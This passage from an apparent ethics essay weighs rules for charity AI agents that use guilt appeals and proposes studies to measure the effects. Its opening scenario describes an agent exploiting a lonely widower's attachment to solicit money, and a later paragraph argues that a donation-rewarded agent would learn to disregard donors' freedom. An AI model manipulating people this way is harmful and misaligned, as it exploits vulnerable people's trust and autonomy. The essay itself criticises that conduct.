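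Walter is 79 and recently widowed. He already gives the clinic $50 a month, the most he can afford. For three months he has chatted with its agent every evening, knowing it is an AI, and he has said nobody else asks about his day. Tonight the agent writes: "You know how it feels when people forget you. Please don't forget these children."

| Rule | Email to Omar | Chat with Walter | Reminder to Nadia |
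|---|---|---|---|
| No guilt | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden if meant to cause guilt |
| Fitting guilt | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed if the records are right |
| Open guilt | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Human rule | Probably allowed | Probably forbidden | Allowed |

The **No guilt** rule protects Omar and Walter, but it also stops the clinic from pointing out a broken promise. The clinic could send Nadia a bare statement of what she has paid, but not if it chose that statement because it would make her feel guilty. A regulator would have to work out why the agent chose each sentence, which is harder than checking whether a claim is true.

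**Fitting guilt** better separates acceptable appeals from unacceptable ones. Under this rule, the agent can't accuse Omar, because it has no evidence about him, or Walter, who has done nothing wrong. The rule also requires the agent to find out more before it writes to Nadia. Since she may have lost her job, the agent should add that she can cancel the pledge if her situation has changed. But the rule depends on disputed views about duty, and a charity that agreed with Singer might want to accuse Omar after a quick look at his salary.

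**Open guilt** is the easiest rule to check, because anyone can see whether the message contains the notice and the link. It would help Omar, who could refuse everything at once. It would do much less for Walter, who already knows he is talking to an AI and may not dare to click a link that seems likely to end his only conversation of the day.

Charities may also resist Open guilt because it could reduce donations. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that chatbots were less persuasive when they disclosed their persuasive intent. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) found that people were less likely to go along with a persuasive AI if they felt it respected their freedom to choose. That is only a correlation, and people may feel freer because they have just said no. But if respecting people's freedom does lower donations, an agent rewarded for donations will learn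 not to respect it.

The **Human rule** covers Walter's case surprisingly well. A human fundraiser who befriended a widower and then used his loneliness in this way would probably break both the British rule on vulnerable donors and the American rule on exploiting relationships. The Human rule protects Omar less, because the British code doesn't specifically ban guilt in emails. It also relies on fundraisers to notice distress and judge when to stop, and an agent may do neither.

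Combining these rules would work better than using any one alone. The agent should need evidence before it suggests that someone has failed in a duty, and every donor should have an easy way to refuse. The combined rule should also keep the protections that human codes give to vulnerable people and to relationships. Nadia's Reminder would pass if it included the notice and the link. Omar's email would fail, and the agent would have to stop asking Walter for money during their chats, even if its requests didn't mention guilt.

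Neither human fundraisers nor AI agents should make unfounded accusations, so the moral standard is much the same for both. The agent's rule is stricter because it sets exact limits, requires evidence in advance and leaves less to judgement during the conversation.

### Which disagreements could evidence settle?

Part of the dispute is factual. Nobody knows whether the same guilt appeal raises less money, or hurts people more, when it comes from an AI. A charity could find out by randomly dividing its donors into four groups. Two would get a guilt appeal, one from a named human and one from an openly labelled AI, and two would get neutral messages from the same senders. The charity should follow the donors for at least two years, recording whether they stopped donating and what they later gave to it and to other charities. It should also ask the people who refused how they felt.

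Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 10 percent of people give after a neutral message, and guilt raises this to 13.5 percent when a human asks but has no effect when an AI asks. The study would need about 2,500 people in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If only 0.35 percent gave, as in the Danish charity's email experiment, it would need far more people.

It is also unclear whether a guilt appeal does more harm to people who never agreed to receive one. *Nudging against consent is effective but lowers welfare* (Gerver, Banerjee and John, 2024) offers a model for studying this. The researchers asked 1,518 British people whether they consented to a nudge, and 29 percent said no. They nudged everyone anyway, by marking £2 as the default donation from an extra payment of up to £10. The people who had refused gave £4.10 on average and the others £4.50,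 a difference that chance could explain. After learning about the nudge, those who had refused scored 1.3 points higher for resentment and about 1.6 points lower for happiness, on scales from 0 to 10.

The people who refused consent may have been less happy to begin with, and some may have resented having their answer ignored more than the nudge itself. Gerver and colleagues adjusted for differences between the groups, but they couldn't randomly assign consent. They also had no group without a default, so the study can't show that the nudge raised any money. A better study of guilt appeals would ask everyone for consent, then randomly send guilt or neutral messages to people in both the consenting and refusing groups. An ethics committee might reasonably allow only a mild guilt appeal for those who refused.

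Researchers could also test whether charities copy one another. They could measure how hard small charities press donors before and after a large rival starts using an agent, and compare the change with that at similar charities whose rivals haven't. If pressure rises more in the first group, the case for a common limit becomes much stronger.

These studies would not settle other disagreements. Suppose researchers found that Walter felt happier after giving, never regretted it, and paid for several children's treatment. A consequentialist might then approve of the agent's message, but someone who thinks it is wrong to use a man's loneliness to get his money would still object, and the findings would not require them to change their mind.
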